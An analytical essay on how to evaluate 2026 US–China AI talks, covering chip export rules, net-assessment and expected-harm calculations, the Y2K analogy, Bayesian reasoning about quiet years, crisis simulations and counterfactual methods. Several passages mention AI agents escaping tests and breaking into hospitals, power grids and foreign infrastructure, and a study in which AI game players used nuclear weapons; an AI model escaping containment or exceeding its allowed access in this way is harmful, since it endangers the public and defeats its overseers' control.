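Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department released a rule on rented computing power. Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but many rented time on them abroad. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China more than a set amount of computing. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation chips can do. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* estimates that this equals roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. The rule also requires licences for certain chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

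A large share of China's advanced computing is at stake. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that computing power rented abroad would supply nearly a third of it by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as proof that America was "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes". Guo called it "a typical act of economic coercion", as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*). Both sides were reacting to the same third of China's computing, and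 whatever part of it the rule removes counts as a gain on the American list and a loss on the Chinese one.

They also disagreed about whether Washington had broken its word. Both Chinese ministries said the rule went against understandings between the two countries. The Business Times described a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept supplying critical minerals. American officials already thought China was shipping too few rare earth magnets, and Bessent and Greer had raised this with He Lifeng earlier in November. Each government could say the other had broken the bargain first. In its defence, the Commerce Department also maintains that its rules have prohibited these rentals since 2023. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) was openly sarcastic about that claim, since companies had been renting for years believing it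 was legal.

Mint reported that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the new rule, so Bessent's department tightened the controls while he was leading the talks. By Giuda's measure, this is unsurprising. A Chinese official might find it harder to discuss shared dangers with someone whose department had just cut China's computing supply. Xi nevertheless hosted Trump on the 19th. In Global Times, Gao's colleague He Weiwen asked only that Washington take concrete steps to address "the negative factors it has introduced".

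The chip rule also shows that a single national interest is only a rough approximation. On 17 November shares in the Chinese AI developers Minimax and Z.AI fell by as much as 6.5% and 6.8% respectively, while shares in the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the rule to hurt one Chinese industry and help another. If the rule speeds up Chinese chipmaking, the US will gain less from it, though Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind.

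It is also unclear whether anyone designed the rule with the talks in mind. Rush Doshi, who worked on China for Biden's National Security Council, attributed it to the scandal that had just brought down Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Chen Hong, a scholar in Shanghai, told Global Times that domestic political pressure and departmental power struggles were driving American policy. Both pointed to domestic politics, whereas someone applying the national interest standard would look for strategy.

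### Gains minus costs

Defence planners use the phrase *net assessment* for comparing two sides' strengths and weaknesses. Applied to talks, it means subtracting what a country paid from what it got:

net gain = gains − (concessions + lost time + information given away).

A gain or loss to a government counts in judging the talks only if it would not have occurred without them. The Lima pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is easy to judge, because each government would probably have done so anyway. According to Brookings, they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement, so both gave up almost nothing by making the pledge.

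The clearest American concession on technology in recent years came out of trade talks. In November 2025 the Commerce Department suspended for a year its "Affiliates Rule", which extended export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by restricted firms (Swanson 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). The two governments were holding no AI talks at the time, so the suspension can't have been made in exchange for them. Trump also lets China buy the H200, an older Nvidia chip, under licence. Nothing public connects this with the AI dialogue, though a critic could call it a concession, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese orders had been few (The Straits Times). Beijing is not known to have given up anything material in the AI talks either.

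One side could lose time if the other keeps it talking while catching up. The remote access rule is probably the best evidence a critic could offer. Lawyers called it long-awaited, and the House had passed a bill on the same subject in January. If Washington delayed the rule to keep relations smooth, Chinese companies got extra months of rented computing. But the bargain that The Business Times described exchanged chip policy for minerals, so any such delay was mainly a result of the trade truce. Since officials now discuss AI inside the trade consultations, outsiders can't cleanly separate the effects of the AI talks from those of the truce. Washington still added restrictions after agreeing to hold AI talks. In June, a month after the Beijing summit, it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two of its newest models, and it has since lifted that order for only the less capable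 one.

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could reveal sensitive information. A good test of whether a model helps people build biological weapons has to specify what dangerous help looks like, and a notice about an escaped agent may reveal how it got out. But the largest leak that American agencies have alleged did not involve diplomacy. On 8 September, the FBI and two other agencies said that Chinese AI companies had extracted billions of tokens (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024 by sending them millions of requests (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). An exchange of test methods might even favour Washington, because outsiders know much less about Chinese laboratories than about American ones.

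Critics have not shown that either country suffered any of these losses in the AI talks, and defenders have not shown that both countries avoided them. Brookings explains how to design future sessions so that nobody gives anything up, but that advice is not evidence about past sessions, and there are no public minutes to check.

The gains are also modest. Beijing takes part as an equal and has avoided an American risk framework, but only because the two sides have no framework at all. It has obtained no relief on chips and no new role for the UN. Washington still has its lead, which Trump estimated in September at a year or more, but the talks did not create it. Both governments have probably given up little because they have agreed on so little. An agreement strong enough to reduce the danger much would likely require both to give something up.

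### Shared danger and the realist reply

This standard explains the governments' behavior well, including Bessent's two roles and Xi's decision to receive Trump three days after a rule that Xi's own ministries had denounced. But it has a serious flaw as a measure of success, because talks can meet it and still leave everybody less safe.

Let *V* be what the talks bring to one's own country, *W* what they bring to the rival, and *k* how much one cares about the gap between them. A government that wants to be ahead as well as safe might score the talks as

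score = *V* + *k*(*V* − *W*).

Suppose that cordial summits persuade both governments to delay requiring companies to report escaped agents. More agents break into hospitals and power grids in both countries, but American defences are better, so the United States loses 1 and China loses 3. An American who cares only about safety (*k* = 0) scores this at −1. With *k* = 1, the score is −1 + (−1 + 3) = +1, so the talks count as a success. Any *k* above one half makes the score positive despite the American loss. The numbers are invented, but Cai described the same trap when she wrote that the harder each side seeks security through technological advantage, the more insecurity both may create.

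It is also hard to fail by this standard, because each government sets its own aims and can change them after the talks. Bessent, for example, promoted a protocol on non-state actors in May and an understanding about military decisions in November, though both may be worth having.

Realist scholars of international relations, who expect states to put their own power and security first, have a good reply to the complaint about shared danger. They would say that states do not keep arrangements that don't serve them, so an agreement that makes the world safer but leaves one party worse off will not last long enough to make anyone safer. In the bargain over chips and minerals, for example, Washington had less reason to hold back on chips once it believed it was getting too few magnets, and the understanding began to break down within weeks. Brookings' advice to ask of each government only what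 it would do for its own reasons relies on much the same argument.

Bessent said in September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". On that view, falling behind is the main danger. That fear is reasonable for weapons and cyberattacks, where a weaker country can be coerced. It applies much less to accidents, because an agent that escapes from a test can shut down a hospital whichever country is ahead. The leading country's agents may even be more dangerous because they are more capable, and the breaches that companies disclosed in 2026 involved American models.

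Realists are right that talks must serve both governments' interests to survive. But talks can last for years because they provide a forum for trade bargaining or a mark of status, while the risk from AI accidents keeps rising.

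## Success as crises that did not happen

One argument for this standard is that the talks are meant to prevent harm, and the other standards are proxies for that. Few people would want a joint statement, an incident channel or new rules for laboratories if crises were certain to be just as frequent and severe without them. Both governments describe the purpose similarly. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks. Global Times reported that Xi asked in Shenzhen for more coordination against the safety risks of AI.

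National advantage is the hardest standard to treat as a proxy for avoiding harm, because a government may want a technological lead or equal status for its own sake. But Bessent defends the American lead partly as protection against cyberattacks.

Proxies can also mislead. If commanders automate faster because they trust a new channel to catch their mistakes, the channel could pass every test even as the danger grows.

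### Putting a number on averted harm

The expected harm from a crisis is its probability multiplied by its cost. Let *p*₀ be the yearly chance of a crisis without the talks and *C*₀ its cost, and let *p*₁ and *C*₁ be the same quantities with the talks. The yearly benefit of the talks is then

*p*₀*C*₀ − *p*₁*C*₁ = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *C*₀ + *p*₁ × (*C*₀ − *C*₁).

The first term on the right is the fall in the crisis's probability times its cost. The second is the fall in its severity times the chance that a crisis still happens. Suppose a crisis would cost $100 billion, and the talks cut its yearly chance from 2% to 1% and the cost of any remaining crisis by a fifth. The lower probability is then worth $1 billion a year and the lower severity $0.2 billion, for a total of $1.2 billion. That would pay for many meetings, although nobody could see the difference in a typical year.

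By this measure, the Lima statement probably achieved very little, because *p*₀ and *p*₁ are almost equal if neither leader would have handed launch decisions to AI anyway. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. That evidence is limited because a secret nuclear project is the least likely to appear in published requests. But China also reserves launch authority for Xi, as chairman of its Central Military Commission, and he has little reason to delegate that authority to software.

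AI Frontiers sees more danger in an arms race, in leaders misjudging each other's AI, and in weapons that shorten decision time than in AI control of nuclear launches. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming nuclear strike and weigh a response. Hypersonic weapons that manoeuvre around sensors could cut this to less than ten. If this is right, talks about early warning would avert more harm than another pledge about launch decisions. An incident channel could also do more than the Lima statement, because it addresses misjudgement directly.

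### The year-2000 problem

It is hard to claim credit for preventing a crisis, because a prevented crisis leaves none of the damage, victims or official inquiries that an actual one does. A long period without a crisis makes this even harder, because the original warnings start to look exaggerated.

People still argue about whether preparation prevented a crisis in 2000 or the risk from the year-2000 computer problem was overstated. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Estimates put the worldwide cost of preparing at about $300 billion, according to Down To Earth. Very little then went wrong. According to Silicon UK, the most serious fault may have been at a nuclear facility in Ishikawa, Japan, where some radiation equipment failed but backups kept the public safe. People soon accused the companies that sold repairs of having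 exaggerated the danger.

The best evidence for the sceptics comes from places that had barely prepared. In *Y2K*, the economist Quiggin notes that the research firm Gartner had expected about 30% of failures to occur before 2000, as computers began to calculate with later dates. Yet 1999 passed without serious incidents, even in schools, businesses and whole countries that had done little. Quiggin concludes that in most cases the best policy was to fix problems when they appeared.

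The lack of disruption also surprised people who had worked on the repairs. The Cult Education Institute's *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*, a press report from just after the date change, quotes a banker who had helped coordinate the work internationally: "We expected there to be some significant blowouts." Paraguay's coordinator had predicted that disruption would force the government to declare martial law. The US State Department had sent non-essential staff home from Russia and three of its neighbours.

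Defenders of the millennium bug repairs can reasonably answer that suppliers distributed corrected software worldwide, so people who had done nothing benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* makes this point and adds that code reviews and preparedness exercises had shown that the damage would have been much greater without the repairs. Some experts quoted at the time also thought they had underestimated how hard other countries had worked.

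The code reviews are the best evidence on this side, because programmers found those faults before the date and the finding doesn't depend on what happened afterwards. They show that some of the repairs prevented real failures, but not that $300 billion was a sensible amount to spend. A technology manager interviewed in CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?* recalled that about 70% of the concern had proved unfounded, but said that banks and hospitals had to do the checking anyway. That seems fair, since nobody knew beforehand which concerns were unfounded.

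The US–China talks are harder to assess than the repairs made for the Year 2000 computer problem. Programmers could find date errors by reading the code, but nobody can list in advance the misunderstandings two governments would have had without talks. Most Year 2000 failures should also have appeared by a known date, and there is no such date for an AI crisis.

### What quiet years can show

Suppose that the talks, if they work, cut the yearly chance of a crisis from 2% to 1%. The chance of ten years in a row without a crisis is then 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, if they work and 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, if they don't. A quiet decade is likely either way, so it should hardly change anyone's mind. For an observer who starts with even odds that the talks work, the odds after *n* quiet years are

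odds = (0.99 / 0.98)ⁿ.

After ten years the odds are about 1.107 to 1, so the observer should be about 52.5% confident that the talks work. To find when the odds reach 20 to 1, set the right-hand side equal to 20:

*n* = ln 20 / ln(0.99 / 0.98) ≈ 295 years.

| Quiet years | Chance if the talks work | Chance if they don't | Confidence that they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 94.1% | 50.8% |
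| 10 | 90.4% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 62.4% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 13.3% | 73.4% |
| 295 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 95.2% |

The last row also shows that waiting would probably fail even if an observer could wait 295 years. If the talks work exactly as supposed, the chance of that many quiet years in a row is still only about 5%.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of a crisis stays constant, that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next, and that everyone would recognise a crisis. The first assumption is surely wrong for AI, whose abilities change from month to month. The calculation also allows only two possibilities, and adding a third explains why prevention makes danger look exaggerated. Suppose the third is that the danger was always tiny, at 0.1% a year with or without talks, and that the observer starts by giving all three equal weight. After ten years without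 a crisis, the observer's confidence that the danger was tiny rises from 33.3% to 36.5%, while confidence that the talks work barely moves, to 33.4%.

We can learn faster from more frequent events. If the talks cut the yearly chance of some smaller incident from 20% to 10%, about 25 years without one would move the odds that the talks work from even to 20 to 1. Direct evidence can teach us even faster. Suppose officials are four times as likely to handle a real warning well if the talks work as if they don't. One warning handled well would then multiply the odds by four, as would about 137 years without a crisis whose yearly chance the talks would cut from 2% to 1%. People who believe only averted crises matter therefore still have good reason to collect evidence on the proxies.

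### When a crisis happens anyway

People can make the opposite mistake after a crisis by concluding that the talks failed. With the same figures, the chance of at least one crisis in ten years is 9.6% if the talks work and 18.3% if they don't. An observer who started at even odds that the talks work, then saw at least one crisis in the decade, should lower that probability only to about 34%. A single year with a crisis halves the odds that the talks work, and it would take about 68 quiet years to restore them.

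Talks may also make a crisis less severe without preventing it. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous craft that loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and a US officer who calls the PLA to say that whatever the craft is doing is unintended. The craft might still ram a Chinese patrol boat and kill sailors. If the call kept Chinese forces from shooting back, the talks would have been very valuable, but the public would hear about a fatal AI accident.

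The claim that talks prevented a crisis is easy to abuse, because an official can always say that things would have been worse without them. It is more convincing if there is a record of what the other side was preparing to do before the two sides spoke.

### Near misses

Since near misses happen more often than crises, they should provide evidence sooner. A useful record would include what the AI system did, what each government believed at the time, and what stopped the event from getting worse. The breaches American companies disclosed in 2026 are a start, but the disclosures mostly describe the agents and the systems they entered. The most informative case would be the hypothetical one LaRoche describes in The Straits Times, where one country's agents get into the other's sensitive infrastructure, but no public record shows that this has happened.

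Counts of near misses are treacherous, though, because people count only what somebody reports:

reported near misses = actual near misses × share reported.

Suppose there are 100 near misses in the first year and companies report 10% of them, so officials see 10. The governments then require companies to report near misses. In the second year there are only 50, but companies report 40% of them, so officials see 20. The official count has doubled even though the actual number of near misses has halved.

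If the talks succeed, the number of recorded AI incidents could well rise. A US–China channel depends on the domestic reporting systems that Triolo described to VOA, and such systems would very likely begin by recording more incidents. A newspaper could then truthfully report that recorded AI incidents had doubled since the talks began.

Analysts can partly correct for this by tracking events that are hard to hide, such as hospitals turning patients away. If reports of minor intrusions rise while these events become less common, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both rise, the danger is probably growing. Analysts should also divide the number of incidents by the number of agents in use, since twice as many agents behaving the same way will cause about twice as many incidents. A fall in incidents per agent could still be due more to better engineering than to diplomacy.

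### Files and memoirs

Historians can sometimes learn what governments believed during a crisis. AI Frontiers notes that in the 1950s Americans believed the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles, and that both "gaps" turned out to be mythical. A file from a future AI incident might be just as revealing if it contained a draft order for retaliation, the notice that arrived an hour later, and a note withdrawing the order because of the notice. That would be about the best possible evidence of an averted crisis.

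Archival evidence that a crisis was averted is slow to appear and easy to read too much into. Ruhl says that most crisis communications are classified, which makes hotlines hard to assess. American archives will probably open long before Chinese ones. Governments also draft many orders they would never have carried out, so a draft order to retaliate shows only that somebody considered it. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and then dropped them.

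Memoirs appear sooner but come from people with reputations to protect. An official who spent two years setting up an incident channel will naturally remember it as important. A memoir is more credible if its author admits that a call did no good, or if someone on the other side independently describes the same message.

### Crisis simulations

Simulations avoid the long wait for real crises, because researchers can run the same invented crisis many times and change only one thing. The obvious experiment would give half the teams a working incident channel and the other half none, then count how many crises end in violence. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment about AI incidents.

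*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes two tabletop exercises that CSIS ran in 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, played the government of "Green State", whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, "Purple State". Researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis, except that one group's intelligence estimate described Purple's AI capabilities and the other's left them unknown.

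The crisis had three rounds. In the first, players picked three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base, killing up to 20 of the ally's personnel and four Green advisers. In the third, Purple attacked much more widely, hitting Green's early-warning radars, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

At first, the average severity of players' responses was statistically indistinguishable whether or not they knew about Purple's AI. The kinds of response they chose may have differed, however. Players who knew Purple's capabilities chose the mildest signals ten times, against four in the other group. Moderate actions that would test Purple made up 60% of the uninformed group's responses, compared with 36% of the informed group's. In the last round, the difference between the groups became statistically significant.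 The informed group made limited strikes meant to leave Purple a way out, while the uninformed group, some of whom argued for "escalating to de-escalate", struck harder, though still without nuclear weapons.

If this result holds in real crises, talks that teach each side how the other uses AI could make crises less severe, even if not rarer. But the evidence is thin. CSIS describes six statistical comparisons between the groups, and only one showed a significant difference. If knowledge made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would still produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time. CSIS also warns that the sample was small and says it would have liked more players from outside the United States.

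The game also couldn't show whether talking prevents crises. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves in advance, so Purple escalated whatever Green said. Players in both groups wanted to communicate directly with the rival, and those who knew less about its AI sought more communication. This suggests that experienced officials would use a channel, but it isn't evidence that a real opponent would respond.

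A proper test would need players who can act freely on both sides, and many more games. Suppose that 40% of games end in strikes without a channel and 20% with one. Researchers would need about 80 games of each kind, or 1,600 people with five players on a side, to have an 80% chance of detecting even that large a difference at the 5% level. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used 580 players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear crises, so the scale isn't absurd, but most researchers can't afford that many players. A designer of such games wrote in War on the Rocks that a few games with and without some factor can reveal trends in behavior but can't support statistical analysis.

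Using AI models as players would be much cheaper, and researchers could run hundreds of games in hours, but they might learn little beyond how the game itself works. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear states with a border dispute. The players avoided war, even when one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they don't claim to know why their results differed from earlier studies in which AI players nearly always used nuclear weapons. If one line of instructions can matter this much, a game could make an incident channel look vital or useless depending on how its designers phrase each side's goals.

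Laboratory bargaining games resemble a real crisis even less, but their players are human. *The Face of Bargaining* reports a two-person game in which experimenters varied whether players could threaten each other and whether they could, or had to, communicate. Pairs had the most trouble agreeing when both players could make threats, and they got the best payoffs only when neither could. Washington and Beijing could both make threats while using their channel, so results from games in which only one player or neither could do so may overstate how well the channel would work.

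### Expert estimates

Researchers can also ask people to estimate the chance of a crisis and how much a policy would reduce it. The largest relevant survey is about nuclear war. Open Nuclear Network, which works to reduce nuclear risk, ran it with the Forecasting Research Institute and surveyed 151 people, according to the network's *ONN Webinar Recap*. Some were nuclear experts and others were "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting political events.

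The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* reports that the median expert gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster gave 1%. PAX sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024) reports that, in the same survey, the median expert thought a secure crisis communications network for all nuclear-armed states would cut this risk by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought it would cut it by 15%.

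These estimates can be put into the expected-harm formula. For the experts, a quarter of 5% is 1.25 percentage points, or at least 125,000 expected deaths averted by 2045. For the superforecasters, 15% of 1% is 0.15 points, or at least 15,000. Multiplying medians like this is crude, but both results are large for a network that physically consists of secure telecommunications equipment. The results differ by a factor of about eight, mostly because the two groups disagree about how high the risk is, and much less because they disagree about how much the network would reduce it.

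The estimates don't transfer directly to the AI channel. The survey concerned a network among all the nuclear powers, and respondents spread the risk fairly evenly over several rivalries, of which the one between China and the United States was only one (Open Nuclear Network, 2024). They were also judging a network that exists and works.

Expertise doesn't remove the uncertainty, either. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) found "an extraordinary level of uncertainty" in such estimates and traced it to deep disagreements about how escalation happens. Forecasters normally improve by finding out whether they were right, but on this subject they may wait a long time. IST's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, produced with the forecasting platform Metaculus, included a question on whether the United States or China would put a neural network into its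 nuclear command systems before 2028. The plan was to settle it with whatever information was public by 2038.

Expert estimates are therefore most useful for deciding which measures to try first. They are poor evidence that an existing measure has worked, because experts cannot observe crises that did not happen.

### What would count against the talks

Neither quiet years nor a crisis can settle whether the talks work, so a critic may reasonably ask whether any evidence could. Defenders should name in advance the observations that would be much more likely if the talks were useless or harmful, because after a crisis they can always claim that it could have been worse.

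Several crises close together would be evidence that the talks don't work. Under the earlier figures, three or more crises in ten years are between seven and eight times as likely if the talks don't work as if they do. An observer who started at even odds would then put the chance that the talks work at about 12%. That many crises would be very unlikely on either assumption, so the observer should also suspect that the danger was greater than 2% a year all along.

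An incident between the two countries could do damage without becoming a crisis. An unanswered call from one side to the other would count against the talks, as would an answer that officials ignored. A call that did harm would be worse. For instance, if one government used a call to pass off a real attack as an accident, the other would have reason to distrust even honest notices.

A steady rise in serious near misses between the two countries would also count against the talks, provided that reporting rules had stayed the same and incidents had grown faster than the number of agents. A large set of two-sided simulations would count against them too if teams with a channel fought as often as teams without one.

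The human control commitment can fail more directly. If Bessent described it correctly in the CNBC interview reported by AsiaOne, then proof that either military had started a major operation with no person involved would mean that this part of the talks had failed. Such proof would be hard to get, because it would probably have to come from a leak or a defector. If either military adopted a written policy that removed people from such decisions, it would be fair to count that against the talks too, even before any operation took place.

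Finally, the talks could increase the danger by making officials complacent. Evidence of this would be a regulator dropping a planned reporting rule because the dialogue was already dealing with AI incidents, or a general citing the channel as a reason to let machines act faster. None of these things was publicly known to have happened by early December 2026, but that is weak evidence in the talks' favour, since the revived dialogue had barely begun and nobody had announced that the channel was open.

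## Would it have happened without the talks?

Suppose that by 2028 serious near misses between the two countries have halved, while reporting rules have stayed the same and companies are running more agents. Defenders of the talks would claim credit, but they would have to show how much of the decline the talks caused (attribution). That depends on what would have happened without the talks (the counterfactual). Nobody can observe this, and people with a stake in the answer tend to assume whatever suits them. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University, notes that leaders defend their policies by describing the disasters other choices would have brought, and use the same kind of reasoning to distance themselves from policies that failed.

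### One history, few cases and a shared cause

Researchers can't test the effect of the talks the way they test a drug, by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others. There is only one US–China relationship, and nobody can rerun 2026 without the talks.

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, calculates a study's degrees of freedom as the number of cases, minus the number of possible causes, minus one. If the result is below zero, the cases alone can't support a causal claim. For a single change in Chinese policy that might be due to the talks, warmer relations, domestic politics or more capable AI models, the result is 1 − 4 − 1 = −4. An analyst can either add other real cases or imagine the same case with one cause removed.

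Adding cases introduces a selection effect, because governments don't choose at random when to talk. Both rounds of official AI talks grew out of summits where the two leaders were trying to repair relations. Friendlier relations could also make officials more willing to answer a call or explain an accident, even without talks.

Imagine twenty years, ten of them friendly and ten hostile. The governments hold AI talks in eight of the friendly years and two of the hostile ones, and the talks have no effect whatever. Officials handle an incident well in 80% of friendly years and 30% of hostile ones. The average for the ten years with talks is then

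(8 × 80% + 2 × 30%) / 10 = 70%,

and for the ten years without talks it is

(2 × 80% + 8 × 30%) / 10 = 40%.

Useless talks would appear to improve the handling of incidents by 30 percentage points. Comparing friendly years only with other friendly years would remove this false effect, but there have been few friendly periods without AI talks. The best candidate is probably the roughly six months between Trump and Xi's meeting in South Korea in October 2025 and the Beijing summit, when a trade truce was in force and the AI talks were still frozen. That is far too short a period to learn much about rare events.

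Selection can also make good talks look bad. Governments may start talking because the danger has grown, just as patients go to hospital because they are ill. The dialogue officially resumed in 2026, a year when American companies disclosed a series of breaches. If incidents keep rising, a simple before-and-after comparison will make the dialogue look harmful.

### What makes a counterfactual credible

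The alternative is to argue about what would have happened without the talks. Some arguments of this kind are easy. Fearon notes that nobody needs a survey to conclude that a gunshot through the heart caused a death. In harder cases, he looks for support from general principles that people have independent reason to believe and from historical facts about the case.

Fearon also borrows a condition from the philosopher Nelson Goodman called *cotenability*, which requires the imagined change to be compatible with everything else the argument holds fixed. His main example is the outbreak of the First World War. Stephen Van Evera argued that European leaders exaggerated the advantage of attacking first, and that if they had understood how strong defence was, they would have mobilised more slowly and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan answered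 that states had adopted offensive plans partly to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, they might have been unable to make credible threats on an ally's behalf, and other wars could have followed. So one can't remove the belief in the advantage of attacking first and hold the rest of 1914 fixed.

On this view, a critic of a counterfactual has to argue that the imagined event would have brought other changes and that these would have affected the outcome. Arguing that the event could never have happened does not count as an objection.

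It is usually easier to imagine events without a small decision than without a large force, because less else has to change. If Bessent had not proposed a notification mechanism to He Lifeng in New York in September 2026, the two governments would very likely not have announced an incident channel five days later, since agencies rarely commit themselves to something that nobody senior has raised. But Xiao Qian had already suggested such a mechanism in May, and so had researchers in Washington, so somebody else might well have proposed it by the spring. Bessent's proposal therefore probably explains the timing of the announcement, but perhaps not the channel's existence.

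A world where the two governments never resumed AI talks is much harder to picture. The talks would probably have stayed suspended because of a wider problem between the two governments, such as a collapse of the trade truce. Chip controls, mineral supplies and military contacts would then be different too, and any of these could affect how the two sides handle an AI incident. Anyone who claims that "without the talks we'd have had a crisis by now" has to explain which of these other differences they are assuming.

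Fearon adds that explaining an event always means explaining why it happened *rather than* something else, and that scholars often leave the alternative unstated. For the incident channel, the alternative could be no communication at all between Washington and Beijing, or a call between Bessent and He Lifeng on their usual line. The channel looks far more valuable compared with no communication than compared with the call.

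### Process tracing

If the talks changed something, they did so through a series of steps, some of which should have left evidence. Process tracing is a method of searching for that evidence within a single case to choose between rival explanations. Its tests differ in what passing or failing them would prove. *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), a newsletter for political scientists, describes a hoop test as one that a hypothesis must pass to be taken seriously. According to BetterEvaluation, a reference site for evaluators, passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it only weakens the explanation. The name refers to a murder suspect found holding a recently fired gun, which is strong evidence of guilt, but a guilty suspect may have put the gun away before anyone arrived.

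Suppose that in 2027 China's internet regulator orders developers to report within 24 hours any AI agent that has entered a foreign computer system, and an American negotiator says the talks led to the order. For that to be true, someone must have raised the subject in a session, the Chinese delegation must have passed it on to the regulator, and the regulator must have acted on it.

The dates provide a hoop test, which a claim must pass to be true but which cannot prove it. For the negotiator to be right, the regulator must have begun drafting the requirement after the two governments first discussed the subject. If a complete draft with the 24-hour limit was already circulating by then, the negotiator is wrong. If drafting began afterwards, the talks may have prompted it, but the regulator could also have been reacting to a breach at a Chinese company that same month. Dates are also evidence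 against the talks having caused the August 2026 pauses at American laboratories.

A smoking gun would be a dated note from the drafting office recording that it had cut the limit from 72 hours to 24 to match a figure the Americans had suggested. Such a note would be unlikely to exist if the talks had played no part. Failing to find one would show little, because the office would keep it secret or might never have written down its reason.

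The table gives each test some invented probabilities, for an observer who starts at even odds that the dialogue caused the rule.

| Test | Chance of passing if the dialogue caused the rule | Chance of passing if it didn't | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: drafting began after the session | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: a note cites the American figure | 20% | 1% | 95% | 45% |

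Outsiders can run hoop tests on the AI talks fairly often, because many of them need only dates. They will rarely find a smoking gun while the files stay closed. The public evidence will therefore be better at showing that the talks did not cause something than that they did, and the resulting list of failures would not prove that the talks achieve nothing.

### A score for effectiveness

Process tracing can suggest whether talks mattered, but it doesn't say how much. Helm and Sprinz (1999), then at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany, devised a score for environmental treaties that does. Let *A* be what countries actually achieved, *N* what they would have achieved with no agreement, and *B* the best they could have attained together. The effectiveness of the agreement is

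*E* = (*A* − *N*) / (*B* − *N*).

A score of 0 means that the agreement made no difference, and 1 means that it achieved everything a perfect agreement would have.

Helm and Sprinz applied their measure to agreements on acid rain. Under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, members promised to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% between 1980 and 1993. Emissions across the European countries in the study fell by 49%, but they could have fallen for other reasons, such as the collapse of Eastern Europe's economies. To estimate the reduction without the agreement, Helm and Sprinz used interviews with officials, environmental campaigners and academics in ten countries, together with estimates from a specialist who covered the whole region. The average estimate was 41%. That leaves 8 percentage points for the agreement and gives it a score of 0.39, which implies that the best attainable cut was a little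 over 60%. A second agreement, on nitrogen oxides, scored 0.31, but that figure depends on a single expert's estimates.

They did not use the promised 30% as the best attainable result because governments tend to promise what they expect to do anyway, which is Downs and colleagues' point about easy treaties. If the target were modest, an ineffective agreement would score high.

For the incident channel, a natural quantity to measure is the time it takes the two governments to confirm what has happened. Suppose an agent from one country gets into a power company in the other, and confirmation takes 24 hours through the channel. The best attainable time is 2 hours. If it would have taken 72 hours without a channel, then

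*E* = (24 − 72) / (2 − 72) = 48/70 ≈ 0.69.

If officials using their ordinary contacts would have managed it in 30 hours, the score drops to 6/28, or 0.21.

| Hours to confirm without a channel (a guess) | Score |
|---|---|
| 72 | 0.69 |
| 48 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0 |
| 20 | −0.22 |

The channel is the same in every row. The last row describes a channel that slowed things down, perhaps because officials waited for a formal notice instead of phoning. The score is also more sensitive to error when the agreement had less room to help. A one-hour error in the guess changes the score by about 0.004 near 72 hours and by about 0.03 near 30. The best attainable time matters little by comparison, since raising it from 2 hours to 12 would lift the first score only from 0.69 to 0.80.

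Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't remove the problem. If one expert says 72 hours and another says 30, the average is 51 and the score is 0.55, which neither of them believes.

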